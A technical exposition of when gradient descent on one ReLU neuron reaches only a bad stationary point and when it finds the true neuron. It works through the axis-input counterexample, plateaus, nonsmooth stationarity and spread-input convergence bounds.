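# Stationary points and global optimality when gradient descent learns a single ReLU neuron

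## One ReLU neuron, its squared loss, and what a stationary-point guarantee promises

An artificial neural network is a function built from many units called neurons. A neuron takes a vector x, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. For the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function is σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A single ReLU neuron is the map x ↦ σ(w·x), where w is the vector of weights and w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Training the neuron means choosing w so that its outputs match given labels. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a short way in the direction that lowers the average error fastest.

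One neuron is the smallest network with any nonlinearity, which makes it a natural test case for theories of training. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) argue that a satisfying explanation of gradient methods on complicated networks should also cover single neurons. They note that the learning problem is not inherently hard, because when a true neuron produced the labels, an algorithm called Isotron recovers it under minimal assumptions. It is hard to determine when plain gradient descent also recovers it.

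The error is not a convex function of w, so gradient descent need not end at the lowest point. For nonconvex functions, the general theory guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. For one ReLU neuron, such a point can be far from the best fit, even when the labels contain no noise.

### The loss and its gradient

Suppose that pairs (x, y) of an input vector and a real-valued label come from some probability distribution, and write E for the average over it. The squared loss of the neuron with weights w is

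F(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − y)²].

Some papers drop the ½, which only doubles the loss and the gradient. In the noiseless ("realizable") setting, every label equals σ(v·x) for one true vector v, so the lowest possible loss is zero. With arbitrary labels, possibly no neuron fits well, so the goal is a loss comparable to that of the best neuron, w*.

The chain rule gives the gradient:

∇F(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y) · 1(w·x > 0) · x],

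where 1(w·x > 0) equals 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input pulls on the weights in proportion to its error, but only if it is active, meaning w·x > 0. An inactive input contributes nothing, however badly the neuron fits it. Strictly, the ReLU has no derivative at zero. As Yehudai and Shamir explain, practical implementations fix σ′(0) at some number between 0 and 1, and the formula above corresponds to σ′(0) = 0.

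Gradient descent starts at some w₀ and repeats w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇F(w_t) with step size η. Stochastic gradient descent replaces ∇F(w_t) with the gradient of the loss on one random example. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as η goes to 0.

The smallest possible data set already shows the difficulty. Take one data point, x = 1 with label y = 1. The loss is

F(w) = ½(max(0, w) − 1)²,

which equals ½ for every w ≤ 0, then falls along a parabola to 0 at w = 1 and rises again. It is not convex. The points w = −1 and w = 1 have losses ½ and 0, so a convex function would have loss at most ¼ at the midpoint w = 0, and this one has ½. The gradient is w − 1 to the right of zero and exactly 0 to the left. Gradient descent from w₀ = 0.5 therefore goes to 1, and from w₀ = −0.5 it never moves. A good start can also go wrong if the steps are long. From w₀ = 3 with η = 1.9, the next point is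 3 − 1.9 × 2 = −0.8. The loss has dropped from 2 to ½, and there it stays.

### Small gradient, small loss, right weights

"Training worked" can mean that the gradient is small, that the loss is close to its minimum, or that the weight vector is close to the best one. In the noiseless setting these goals have a definite order of strength. The ReLU never changes faster than its argument, so

F(w) ≤ ½ ‖w − v‖² E‖x‖²,

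and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the gradient formula gives

‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2 F(w) E‖x‖².

Weights near v therefore give a small loss, and a small loss implies a small gradient, but neither converse holds. In the one-point example, w = −5 has zero gradient but loss ½. To see that a small loss doesn't imply weights near v, suppose there are two equally likely inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), with labels from the true vector v = (1, 1). The neuron w = (1, 0) has loss 0.000025 but lies at distance 1 from v, and w = (1, −5) has the same loss at distance 6. The neuron's outputs on these inputs hardly depend on the second weight, so a small loss doesn't determine it.

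Optimisation theory mostly settles for the weakest goal, finding a point where the gradient is small, because getting close to the lowest value can take far too many evaluations. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, recall a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin. For general functions of d variables with a well-behaved gradient, the worst-case number of evaluations needed to get within ε of the lowest value grows at least like (1/ε)^d. With 20 weights and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10²⁰. The number needed to find an ε-stationary point, where the gradient has length at most ε, need not depend on d.

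### The descent inequality and its rate

The standard argument assumes that F is L-smooth: for any two points u and w, the gradients differ by at most L‖u − w‖. Along the segment from w to u the gradient can then drift only so far from its value at w, and integrating along the segment gives the descent inequality

F(u) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(u − w) + (L/2)‖u − w‖².

Now let u be the next point of gradient descent with step size 1/L, so that u − w = −∇F(w)/L. The linear term contributes −‖∇F(w)‖²/L and the quadratic term gives back half of it, leaving

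F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − ‖∇F(w_t)‖²/(2L).

Every step with a large gradient buys a sizeable drop in the loss, and the loss can fall by at most F(w₀) − inf F in total. Adding up T steps, and noting that the smallest squared gradient is no larger than the average one,

min over t < T of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2L(F(w₀) − inf F)/T.

For example, with L = 1, an initial gap of 0.25 and a target gradient length of 0.01, the bound requires 2 × 0.25/T ≤ 0.0001, so T must be at least 5,000 steps.

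That figure is slightly too high. *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2021) replaces the right-hand side with 4L(F(w₀) − inf F)/(3T + 2), counting the final point among the candidates, and gives a one-variable function that attains this bound. This reduces the count in the example to 3,333 steps. The order of growth cannot improve without further assumptions, because Carmon and colleagues proved that every algorithm, even a randomised one with access to all higher derivatives, needs on the order of 1/ε² queries on some L-smooth function. The dimension of their hard functions grows as ε shrinks, so the result does not rule out faster methods when d is small.

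The right-hand side contains L, the initial gap and the number of steps. The loss at the point reached appears nowhere. All that follows about it is that it does not exceed the starting loss. In the one-point example, gradient descent from w₀ = −0.5 meets the guarantee before taking a step, since the gradient there is exactly zero, and the loss is ½ forever. Carmon and colleagues call near-stationarity "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality" for arbitrary smooth functions. Kakade, in *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*, a set of lecture notes, adds a practical point: it is computationally difficult even to tell whether the point reached is near a saddle point, a local minimum or a global one. (A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. A saddle point is a stationary point from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others.)

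Knowing that a function has just one stationary point does not, in general, help either. Carmon and colleagues describe the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function, which has exactly one. Jarre showed that any method that chooses its steps by line search, trying out step lengths along the way, takes exponentially many steps to bring this function's value within ε of the minimum. Cartis and co-authors later explained this by showing that the function has points where the gradient's norm is less than ε but the value is much more than ε above the minimum. So after proving that the only exact stationary point is the right one, one must still show that a *nearly* zero gradient implies a nearly optimal loss, and bound how far the loss is from optimal in terms of the gradient's size.

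Such proofs exist for particular problems, including phase retrieval (recovering a vector from measurements whose signs are missing) and low-rank matrix completion. Each proof uses special structure in the problem. For one ReLU neuron, that structure has to come from the distribution of inputs and labels.

### Gradients that jump

The ReLU loss is not L-smooth for any L. In the one-point example, the gradient is 0 at w = −0.0005 and about −1 at w = 0.0005, so L would have to be at least about 1,000. The gradient jumps at w = 0, so pairs of points closer to 0 on either side require arbitrarily large L. With a finite sample, such jumps occur on the hyperplanes w·xᵢ = 0, one for each input. Averaging over a smooth density of inputs removes the jumps everywhere except at w = 0, where the limit of the gradient depends on the direction from which w approaches 0.

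Whether a jump in the gradient can break the descent inequality depends on the sign of the label. As w·x rises through zero, the slope contributed by an input with label y jumps from 0 to −y. If y is positive, the graph bends downwards there, which cannot break the inequality because it is only an upper bound on the loss. To show this, we write the loss on one example as a function of z = w·x and subtract ½z². For y ≥ 0 the result is concave, so it lies below its tangent lines. Averaging over examples gives the descent inequality with L equal to the largest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. Every label in the noiseless setting is non-negative, so the rate derived above still holds in full there. Gradient descent therefore does reach a point where the gradient, as the formula computes it, is small. The remaining question is how good the loss is at such a point.

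With arbitrary labels, a small gradient is not even necessary for a near-optimal fit. Suppose the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 are equally likely and both have label −1. The loss is F(w) = ¼[(|w| + 1)² + 1], which has a V-shaped kink at its global minimum w = 0. At every other w, the gradient's length is greater than ½. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 eventually alternates between roughly 0.026 and −0.026, very close to the best neuron, but the gradient never becomes small unless an iterate lands exactly on zero.

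### Clarke and directional stationarity

A function has no gradient at a kink, so "stationary" can't mean that the gradient is zero there and needs a new definition. *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization* (Li, So and Ma, 2020) compares several definitions, two of which matter here.

- A point is Clarke stationary if zero lies in the convex hull of the limits of gradients at nearby points where the gradient exists.
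- A point is directionally stationary if the one-sided slope is non-negative in every direction, so that no direction descends to first order.

Directional stationarity implies Clarke stationarity, but the converse fails. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the one-point loss ½(max(0, w) − 1)², which has a kink at w = 0. The gradient is 0 to the left of the kink and approaches −1 as w approaches 0 from the right. The convex hull of these two values is [−1, 0], which contains zero, so w = 0 is Clarke stationary. But it is not directionally stationary, because the slope to the right is −1.

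Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, prefer the directional notion of stationarity for studying gradient descent. They point out that t = 0 is a Clarke stationary point of both |t| and −|t|, but gradient descent stays near it only on |t|, since any small displacement grows on −|t|. They add that kinks matter even though they occupy zero volume, because gradient descent often visits them.

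Whether the zero neuron, w = 0, counts as stationary depends on both the definition and the convention for σ′(0). With σ′(0) = 0 no input is active, so the computed gradient is zero on every data set and gradient descent started there stays there. Yet the true slope at zero in direction u is −E[y σ(u·x)]. In the noiseless setting with u = v this is −E[σ(v·x)²], which is negative unless all the labels are zero, so gradient descent stops there only because of the convention. Yehudai and Shamir observe that if σ′(0) > 0, the first step from zero is proportional to E[y x], which for noiseless labels and spherically symmetric inputs points exactly along v. For standard Gaussian inputs E[y x] = v/2, so with σ′(0) = 1 and step size 2 a single exact step lands on v. They regard this as a peculiarity of one starting point and one convention, since the gradient just beside zero need not point towards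 v.

Deciding whether a point is stationary can be computationally hard for nonsmooth functions. Tian and So (2023) proved in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* that checking a form of approximate stationarity for piecewise-linear functions is co-NP-hard. Ye (2026) asked in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* whether the task becomes easy when the number of variables d is small. Direct enumeration takes time s^{O(d)}, where s is the length of the problem's description. Ye proved that the hard versions of the test are W[1]-hard in d, which is strong evidence that no algorithm runs in time f(d) times a fixed polynomial in s, for any function f. The stronger claim that the exponent must grow in proportion to d relies on an assumption about finding cliques in graphs. This assumption is weaker than the Exponential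 Time Hypothesis, and the recent refutation of that hypothesis does not refute it.

These results concern piecewise-affine functions and certain small convolutional networks. Stationarity is far easier to check for one neuron with squared loss, non-negative labels and a finite sample. Suppose some non-zero input xᵢ with a positive label lies exactly on its kink, w·xᵢ = 0. The slopes of the loss in the directions xᵢ and −xᵢ then sum to a negative number, so the loss decreases in at least one of those directions. A point is therefore directionally stationary exactly when the gradient formula gives zero and no such input lies on its kink. Checking this takes one pass through the data.

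### What saddle-escape theorems add

A well-known strengthening of the small-gradient guarantee concerns strict saddles. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) defines a strict saddle of a twice-differentiable loss as a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue. Near such a point s, one step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement w − s by approximately I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. A negative eigenvalue −μ gives a factor 1 + ημ > 1, so any displacement in that direction grows. Lee and co-authors made this argument rigorous in 2016, proving that with a fixed step size below 1/L, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle have total volume zero. Musat and Boumal extended this result to a version of gradient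 descent that chooses its step size by line search.

The theorem covers only strict saddles, so gradient descent can still converge to other bad stationary points. Musat and Boumal give the example x³, whose stationary point at 0 is not strict because the curvature there is zero. Starting from x = 0.5 with step size ⅓, gradient descent moves to 0.25, then 0.1875, and slowly approaches 0, although x³ decreases without bound for negative x. The theorem also doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes. Musat and Boumal cite work showing that it can need exponentially many steps to leave a strict saddle when started in some regions of positive volume, while adding random noise reduces the time to polynomial.

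The proof breaks down at kinks because its linearisation requires second derivatives. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) recovers part of the result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single input variable and an affine target function. For these networks, gradient descent avoids most saddle points from almost every starting point, and if a run's loss converges to a value below an explicit threshold, that value is zero. However, the preprint of *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-variable function with a kinked saddle at the origin that gradient descent with any step size below ¼ cannot escape, even though the saddle has directions of second-order descent.

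The known general theorems on escaping saddles of nonsmooth functions require every saddle to be "active", meaning that the function is smooth with negative curvature along some surface through the point and changes sharply off that surface. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) shows that a loss can meet this condition and still have false local minima. Its example is phase retrieval with an absolute-value loss and Gaussian measurements. Averaged over the distribution, this loss has no false local minima. On a finite sample of at least 2d measurements in dimension d, every stationary point is almost surely either a local minimum or an active saddle, so the escape theorems apply. But for any fixed d ≥ 4, the probability that the sample loss has a false local minimum stays above 0.136 as the sample grows.

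They explain this with the function −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n random numbers with mean zero. However large n is, c is positive half the time, and then the kink creates a local minimum at t = 0, where the averaged function −t² has its peak. Phase retrieval is a different problem from learning a ReLU neuron, but both losses have kinks, so a result for the full distribution does not automatically hold for a finite sample.

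For one ReLU neuron on a finite sample, Li and colleagues state that every directionally stationary point of the least-squares problem is a local minimum. Along a short enough segment from w in any direction, the set of active inputs does not change, so the loss is a convex quadratic in the distance travelled. If the loss does not fall at first, convexity means it does not fall anywhere on that segment. A theorem about avoiding saddles therefore rules out none of these stationary points, and the bad ones are all local minima.

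Many of these stationary points lie in flat regions. Where the troublesome inputs are inactive, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so it gives gradient descent no direction of escape. The region also has positive volume, so a guarantee for "almost every start" does not rule out getting stuck there. In the one-point example, the flat region is half of the line, and a start drawn from a standard Gaussian fails with probability ½. Failure can be much more likely in higher dimensions. Yehudai and Shamir constructed noiseless data, with all inputs on the coordinate axes, for which a random start fails with probability exponentially close to 1.

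## Inputs on the coordinate axes, where gradient descent stops at the wrong neuron

The data on which Yehudai and Shamir proved that a random start almost always fails are the one-point example repeated along every axis. In dimension d there are d equally likely inputs. The i-th is xᵢ = bᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i and bᵢ is a sign, +1 or −1. The true vector v has entries bᵢ/√d, so it has length 1, and every input has the label v·xᵢ = 1/√d. Each input involves only one weight, so the loss splits into d separate terms:

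F(w) = (1/2d) Σᵢ (max(0, bᵢwᵢ) − 1/√d)².

With a moderate step size, a weight that starts with the same sign as bᵢ moves to its correct value bᵢ/√d. If a weight starts with the opposite sign, the neuron is inactive on the corresponding input, so the weight's gradient is exactly zero and it never moves.

### A run in two dimensions

Let d = 2 with both signs positive, so that the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and v = (0.707, 0.707). Gradient descent starts at (0.3, −0.2) with step size 1. The first weight's distance to 0.707 halves at every step, so the weight goes to 0.504, 0.605 and then 0.656. The second weight stays at −0.2 because the neuron is inactive on the input (0, 1). After ten steps the gradient has length 0.0002. Gradient descent converges to (0.707, −0.2), where the gradient is zero and the loss is ¼ × 0.707² = 0.125, compared with 0 at v and 0.25 for the zero neuron.

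At this step size the signs of the two starting weights settle the outcome:

| Signs of the start | Limit of gradient descent | Loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | (0.707, 0.707) | 0 |
| +, − | (0.707, starting w₂) | 0.125 |
| −, + | (starting w₁, 0.707) | 0.125 |
| −, − | the start itself | 0.25 |

If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, each row has probability ¼. In d dimensions, gradient descent reaches v only when all d weights start with the right sign. This happens with probability 2^(−d), which is less than one in a million for d = 20.

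### The theorem and its proof

Yehudai and Shamir draw each starting weight independently from its own distribution, which covers the usual Gaussian and uniform starts. For any such distributions, they construct inputs in the unit ball and a true vector of length 1 for which, with probability at least 1 − exp(−d/4), the loss always stays at least 1/(8d) above its minimum. The result holds for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and gradient flow, with the convention σ′(0) = 0.

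The first step of the proof is to choose the signs bᵢ so that each input i is active at the start with probability at most ½. If weight i is at least as likely to start positive as not, then bᵢ = −1, and otherwise bᵢ = +1. If the distribution of the initial weights is symmetric, any signs work. The data depend on this distribution but not on the particular draw.

An input that starts inactive stays inactive. Under gradient descent, only xᵢ contributes to the i-th entry of the gradient, and it contributes nothing while it is inactive, so wᵢ doesn't change and xᵢ is still inactive at the next step. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't change wᵢ either, because every other input xⱼ has a zero i-th entry and xᵢ is inactive. Under gradient flow, wᵢ has zero velocity while xᵢ is inactive, so xᵢ never becomes active.

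Each frozen weight adds 1/(2d²) to the loss, so d/4 frozen weights add 1/(8d). The mean number of active inputs is at most d/2, so fewer than d/4 weights freeze only if the number of active inputs exceeds its mean by more than d/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sum of d independent variables between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by s with probability at most exp(−2s²/d). Setting s = d/4 gives a bound of exp(−d/8), whereas the paper gives exp(−d/4).

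The stated bound is false for this construction. With d = 24 and a symmetric start, fewer than six weights freeze with probability 0.0033, which exceeds the stated exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025, and a run with five frozen weights ends with a loss below 1/(8d). The conclusion still holds with the smaller exponent, which bounds the chance of avoiding the trap by about four in a million at d = 100.

The loss floor of 1/(8d) and the labels both shrink as the dimension d grows. The zero neuron, which always outputs zero, has loss 1/(2d), so the floor is a quarter of its loss. A symmetric start typically freezes about half the weights and ends with half the zero neuron's loss.

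Later papers restricted the inputs because of this theorem. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, concluded that gradient methods are likely to fail on ReLU neurons without additional assumptions. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, made the stronger claim that it is impossible to ensure convergence without some assumption on the distribution.

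Only the exponential probability bound requires the starting weights to be independent. For any distribution of starting weights, even a correlated one, averaging over random signs shows that some choice of the bᵢ makes the expected number of active inputs at most d/2. By Markov's inequality, at least d/4 weights then freeze with probability at least ⅓.

An initialization that uses the data can keep gradient descent from stopping at the wrong neuron. For example, Frei and colleagues start at zero with the convention σ′(0) = 1. On the axis data, the first step then points along v, so every input is active after that step.

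### Zero slope and step size

Gradient descent can stop at the wrong neuron because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that if the activation's slope is at least some γ > 0 everywhere, gradient descent converges to v from any starting point. They assume that the inputs and the activation's slope are bounded, the step size η is small, and the smallest eigenvalue λ of E[xxᵀ] is positive. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to v by at most 1 − λγ²η.

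The axis data satisfy these conditions with λ = 1/d. If a leaky ReLU, which outputs 0.1z for negative z, replaces the ReLU in the two-dimensional run, the second weight rises from −0.2, turns positive on the sixth step and continues to 0.707.

With the ordinary ReLU, no step size can move a frozen weight, because its gradient is zero. Large steps can also freeze a weight that started well, as in the one-point example. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyzes this for a ReLU unit whose output passes through a second trainable weight. When the two weights are equal and the target is 1, a unit that starts in the valley around the positive solution stays active forever if the step size is at most √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.6. Above that threshold, it can jump to the inactive side, which the paper calls an absorbing state. In the paper's numerical runs above the threshold, typical active units eventually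 became inactive, and this took longer when the step size was closer to the threshold.

### The part of the loss that a small gradient controls

The axis data are a special case of something that holds for every noiseless problem. The gradient formula gives

∇F(w)·(w − v) = E[1(w·x > 0) (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) (w·x − v·x)].

Yehudai and Shamir observe that no input contributes a negative amount here. The function σ never decreases, so the two differences never have opposite signs. For the ReLU the same reasoning gives a more exact statement. Take an active input and write a = w·x, which is positive, and b = v·x. If b ≥ 0, the contribution is (a − b)², which is exactly the squared error on that input. If b < 0, the true output is 0 and the squared error is a², while the contribution is a(a − b), which is larger. Averaging over inputs gives the active-input inequality:

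∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ E[1(w·x > 0) (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²].

The right-hand side is the mean squared error on active inputs, with inactive ones counted as zero. Call it the active error. The left-hand side is at most ‖∇F(w)‖ ‖w − v‖. Splitting the loss into its active and inactive parts therefore gives

F(w) ≤ ½ ‖∇F(w)‖ ‖w − v‖ + ½ E[1(w·x ≤ 0) σ(v·x)²].

The gradient appears only in the first term. At a stationary point that term is zero, so the neuron fits every active input exactly, and the whole remaining loss is

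F(w) = ½ E[1(w·x ≤ 0) σ(v·x)²].

This is half the sum of the true neuron's squared outputs on the inputs where the learner outputs zero, each weighted by its input's probability. In the two-dimensional run, the learner outputs zero on (0, 1), which has probability ½ and true output 0.707, so the result is ½ × ½ × 0.707² ≈ 0.125, as before.

Gradient descent also reduces the active error at a guaranteed rate. Let R² = E‖x‖². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds ‖∇F(w)‖² by R² times the active error. Expanding ‖w_{t+1} − v‖² then shows that each step of size η ≤ 1/R² lowers the squared distance to v by at least η times the current active error. Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, the smallest active error among the first T iterates is at most ‖w₀ − v‖²/(ηT). So on noiseless data, whatever the input distribution, gradient descent with such a step size never moves away from v, and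 the smallest active error it has reached tends to zero. Any failure to learn v's outputs therefore comes from inputs on which the neuron is inactive.

A similar fact holds for arbitrary labels when the sample is finite and the input vectors are linearly independent. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that every example is then either inactive or fitted exactly when the gradient is zero. The gradient is a linear combination of the active inputs with their errors as coefficients, so linear independence means it is zero only if all those errors are zero. The noiseless argument does not require linearly independent inputs.

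### Plateaus without walls

For noiseless labels, no bad stationary point is a strict local minimum, because moving from it straight toward v never increases the loss. Along a ray w = v + su, with s growing from 0, w·x either stays at v·x or moves steadily away from it in one direction for each input x. Because σ never decreases, σ(w·x) also moves away from σ(v·x) or stays level, so the squared error on that input never falls as s grows, and neither does the average over inputs.

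Equivalently, the loss never increases along the straight line from any w to v. Every w other than v has points arbitrarily close by with a loss no higher than its own, so it cannot be a strict local minimum. The proof relies on the labels being noiseless. With other labels, an output that moves away from σ(v·x) may move closer to the label.

In the two-dimensional run, only the second weight changes along the line from (0.707, −0.2) to v. The loss stays at 0.125 for a distance of 0.2, then falls to 0 at v. The gradient is zero on that first stretch, so gradient descent does not move toward v. With d axes there are 2^d − 1 such plateaus, one for each non-empty set of weights with the wrong sign. If k weights have the wrong sign, the loss on the plateau is k/(2d²).

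### Inputs on both sides of each axis

The construction so far has inputs on only one side of each axis, but training still fails with inputs on both sides. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron*, studied inputs that land on +eᵢ and −eᵢ with equal probability, so every non-zero weight has an active input. If vᵢ is positive and wᵢ is negative, the input eᵢ has a positive label but is inactive. The input −eᵢ is active and has label 0, so each time stochastic gradient descent draws it, wᵢ shrinks towards zero by a constant factor, never crossing zero if the step size is below 1.

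In two dimensions, let the four inputs (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) be equally likely, and keep the same v, start and step size. Gradient descent converges to (0.707, 0), where the loss is 0.0625, compared with 0.125 for the zero neuron. Unlike the plateaus, this point is not even directionally stationary. The input (0, 1) has a positive label and lies exactly on the neuron's kink, so raising the second weight above zero lowers the loss at an initial rate of 0.177. Gradient descent still converges there because the second weight approaches zero from below, where the loss falls as the weight rises.

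Nor is the loss badly shaped on a large scale. Wu and colleagues show that for symmetric inputs and noiseless labels the mean squared error (their loss, without the ½) lies between ¼ and 1 times the quadratic E[((w − v)·x)²]. A small loss therefore does imply nearly correct weights in every direction that the inputs cover. Even so, if the signs of v's entries are random, the expected final loss of stochastic gradient descent is at least half that of the zero neuron, for every initial step size below 1. (The theorem also prints a bound twice as large, which the proof does not support.)

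An experiment in this setting used 1,024 dimensions and the best of seven initial step sizes for each sample size. The error of stochastic gradient descent levelled off at a constant, while an update that drops the factor 1(w·x > 0) brought the error close to zero.

### Nearly orthogonal random inputs

The inputs don't need to lie exactly on the axes either. Lai and colleagues find the same freezing with random high-dimensional vectors, which are nearly orthogonal to one another. In their simplest case, there are two examples with positive labels and x₁·x₂ < 0, and the initial w makes w·x₁ slightly negative and w·x₂ slightly positive. Gradient descent moves w along x₂ to fit the second example, which lowers w·x₁ further. The first example therefore never becomes active, and the run ends at a local minimum that is not global. This problem is also noiseless, since some neuron fits both examples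 perfectly.

They also trained a pair of neurons, one with positive and one with negative output, on ten Gaussian inputs in 2,000 dimensions with labels of both signs. From a random start, some positively labelled examples did not stay active, and training did not reach the global minimum. In runs with a single neuron and ten inputs in 50 dimensions, the neuron fitted different subsets of the examples from two random starts.

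Choosing the initialization based on the data matrix can avoid this problem. Lai and colleagues prove that if the neuron starts slightly active on every example, and the dimension is large compared with the square of the number of examples n, gradient descent reaches a global minimum with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cn) for some constant c. This does not contradict the negative theorem, which assumes a random initialization independent of the data.

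*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien, 2025) considers wide networks trained on orthogonal inputs, in runs where the loss converges to zero. A neuron whose output has the wrong sign for an example becomes inactive on it after a finite time and cannot become active on it again. As Lai and colleagues describe the result, the network still succeeds because, with high probability, at least one neuron can fit each example.

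Suppose each neuron independently has a ¼ chance of starting active on a given example with the right output sign. In a network of 100 neurons, the probability that none does is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. A single ReLU neuron with a positive output and a symmetric initialization starts inactive on the example with probability ½.

### Smoothing the inputs into small clusters

A distribution on d isolated points is artificial, but Yehudai and Shamir remark that the same argument works for a mixture of smooth distributions concentrated around those points. The argument holds for a limited training time, but whether it holds forever depends on the shape of the clusters. If each cluster spreads only along its own axis, the proof works unchanged and frozen weights stay frozen.

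If the clusters spread in all directions, the active-input inequality rules out most of the old stationary points. At a stationary point, w·x must equal v·x on every active input. If the active inputs fill even a tiny ball, this forces w = v. The only other stationary points are those where no input is active.

Smoothing the inputs replaces exact stationary points with points where the gradient is tiny and the loss is just as bad. In the two-dimensional example, smoothing adds independent random offsets with mean zero and standard deviation s to both entries of each input. The inputs around (1, 0) then have small second entries, so fitting them exactly requires the correct second weight. Near the weights (0.707, −0.2), this produces a gradient of ½s²(w₂ − 0.707) in the second weight. For s = 0.01, the gradient's length is about 0.000045, while the loss is still about 0.125. With step size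 1, the second weight needs more than 4,000 steps to get close enough to zero for the neuron to become active on the other cluster. The number of steps grows like 1/s², so it exceeds 400,000 at s = 0.001.

Yehudai and Shamir attribute the failure to the inputs lying in a few well-separated regions. For their positive results, they therefore assume that in every two-dimensional projection, the density of the inputs stays above a fixed positive level near the origin.

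## Spread-out inputs without a bias term, where gradient descent finds the true neuron

On the axis data, every active input is orthogonal to every inactive one, so the frozen weights never change. Yehudai and Shamir rule out such data with the spread condition. It requires constants α, β > 0 such that, for every weight vector w other than v, the inputs projected onto the plane spanned by w and v have density at least β everywhere within distance α of the origin.

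Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition in every dimension, because each projection is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Its density at distance 2 from the origin is 0.0215, so α = 2 and β = 0.0215 work. Mixing a small share of Gaussian inputs into another distribution is also enough. The axis data do not satisfy it because a finite set of points has no density.

### Why a small gradient now implies a good fit

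Suppose the true vector v has length 1, w has length at most 2, and the angle θ between them is at most π − δ. Under the spread condition, Yehudai and Shamir prove that

∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ κ ‖w − v‖², with κ = (α⁴β / 8√2) sin³(δ/4).

The theorem covers any non-decreasing activation with slope at least γ between 0 and 2α, with an extra factor of γ² in κ. The limit on the length of w keeps w·x inside that interval. The ReLU has slope 1 at every positive argument, so it doesn't need the limit.

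By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at least κ‖w − v‖. Since F(w) ≤ ½‖w − v‖² E‖x‖², it follows that

F(w) ≤ E‖x‖² ‖∇F(w)‖² / (2κ²).

A small gradient therefore implies a small loss, as long as w doesn't point almost exactly away from v.

The proof uses the fact behind the active-input inequality, that no input contributes a negative amount to ∇F(w)·(w − v). Yehudai and Shamir can therefore bound this inner product from below using only the inputs with both w·x > 0 and v·x > 0. On these inputs the ReLU changes nothing, so each contributes exactly ((w − v)·x)². In the plane of w and v, each of the two conditions defines a half-plane whose boundary passes through the origin, because the neuron has no bias term. The half-planes overlap in a wedge with angle π − θ, which is at least δ. The part of the wedge within radius α of the origin is a pie slice where the density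 is at least β. The inner product is therefore at least β‖w − v‖² times the integral of (u·y)² over points y in the slice, where u is the unit vector along w − v.

This integral is smallest when u is perpendicular to the slice's bisector. Yehudai and Shamir bound it from below by fitting two rectangles inside the slice, which gives the constant in κ. The exact minimum for a slice of angle δ is α⁴(δ − sin δ)/8. At δ = π/2, this is about 14 times their bound. For Gaussian inputs and w at a right angle to v, κ is 0.0017 with the rectangle bound and 0.025 with the exact minimum.

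As w turns towards −v, the slice closes and κ falls to zero, so the theorem rules out other stationary points everywhere except on the ray opposite v. Yehudai and Shamir check that ray directly. At w = −av with a > 0, the active inputs are those with v·x < 0. On these inputs the label is 0 and the neuron's output is positive, so the gradient is not zero. The only possible stationary point besides v is therefore the origin.

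### Geometric convergence from about half of all short starts

Because κ depends on the angle, a convergence proof must keep the angle away from π throughout the run. Yehudai and Shamir do this by starting within distance 1 of v. If ‖w − v‖ < 1, then w·v > ½‖w‖², so the angle is below π/2 and the length of w is below 2. The theorem applies with δ = π/2, the distance to v shrinks, and w stays in the ball. For gradient flow this gives

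‖w(t) − v‖² ≤ ‖w(0) − v‖² e^(−ρt), with ρ = α⁴β/210.

Gradient descent also converges geometrically if the step size is small, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. The proof allows η up to ρ/(2E‖x‖⁴) and shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − ηρ/2. For ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs, E‖x‖⁴ = 120 and ρ = 0.0016, so the bound guarantees that the squared distance halves only after more than 120 million steps.

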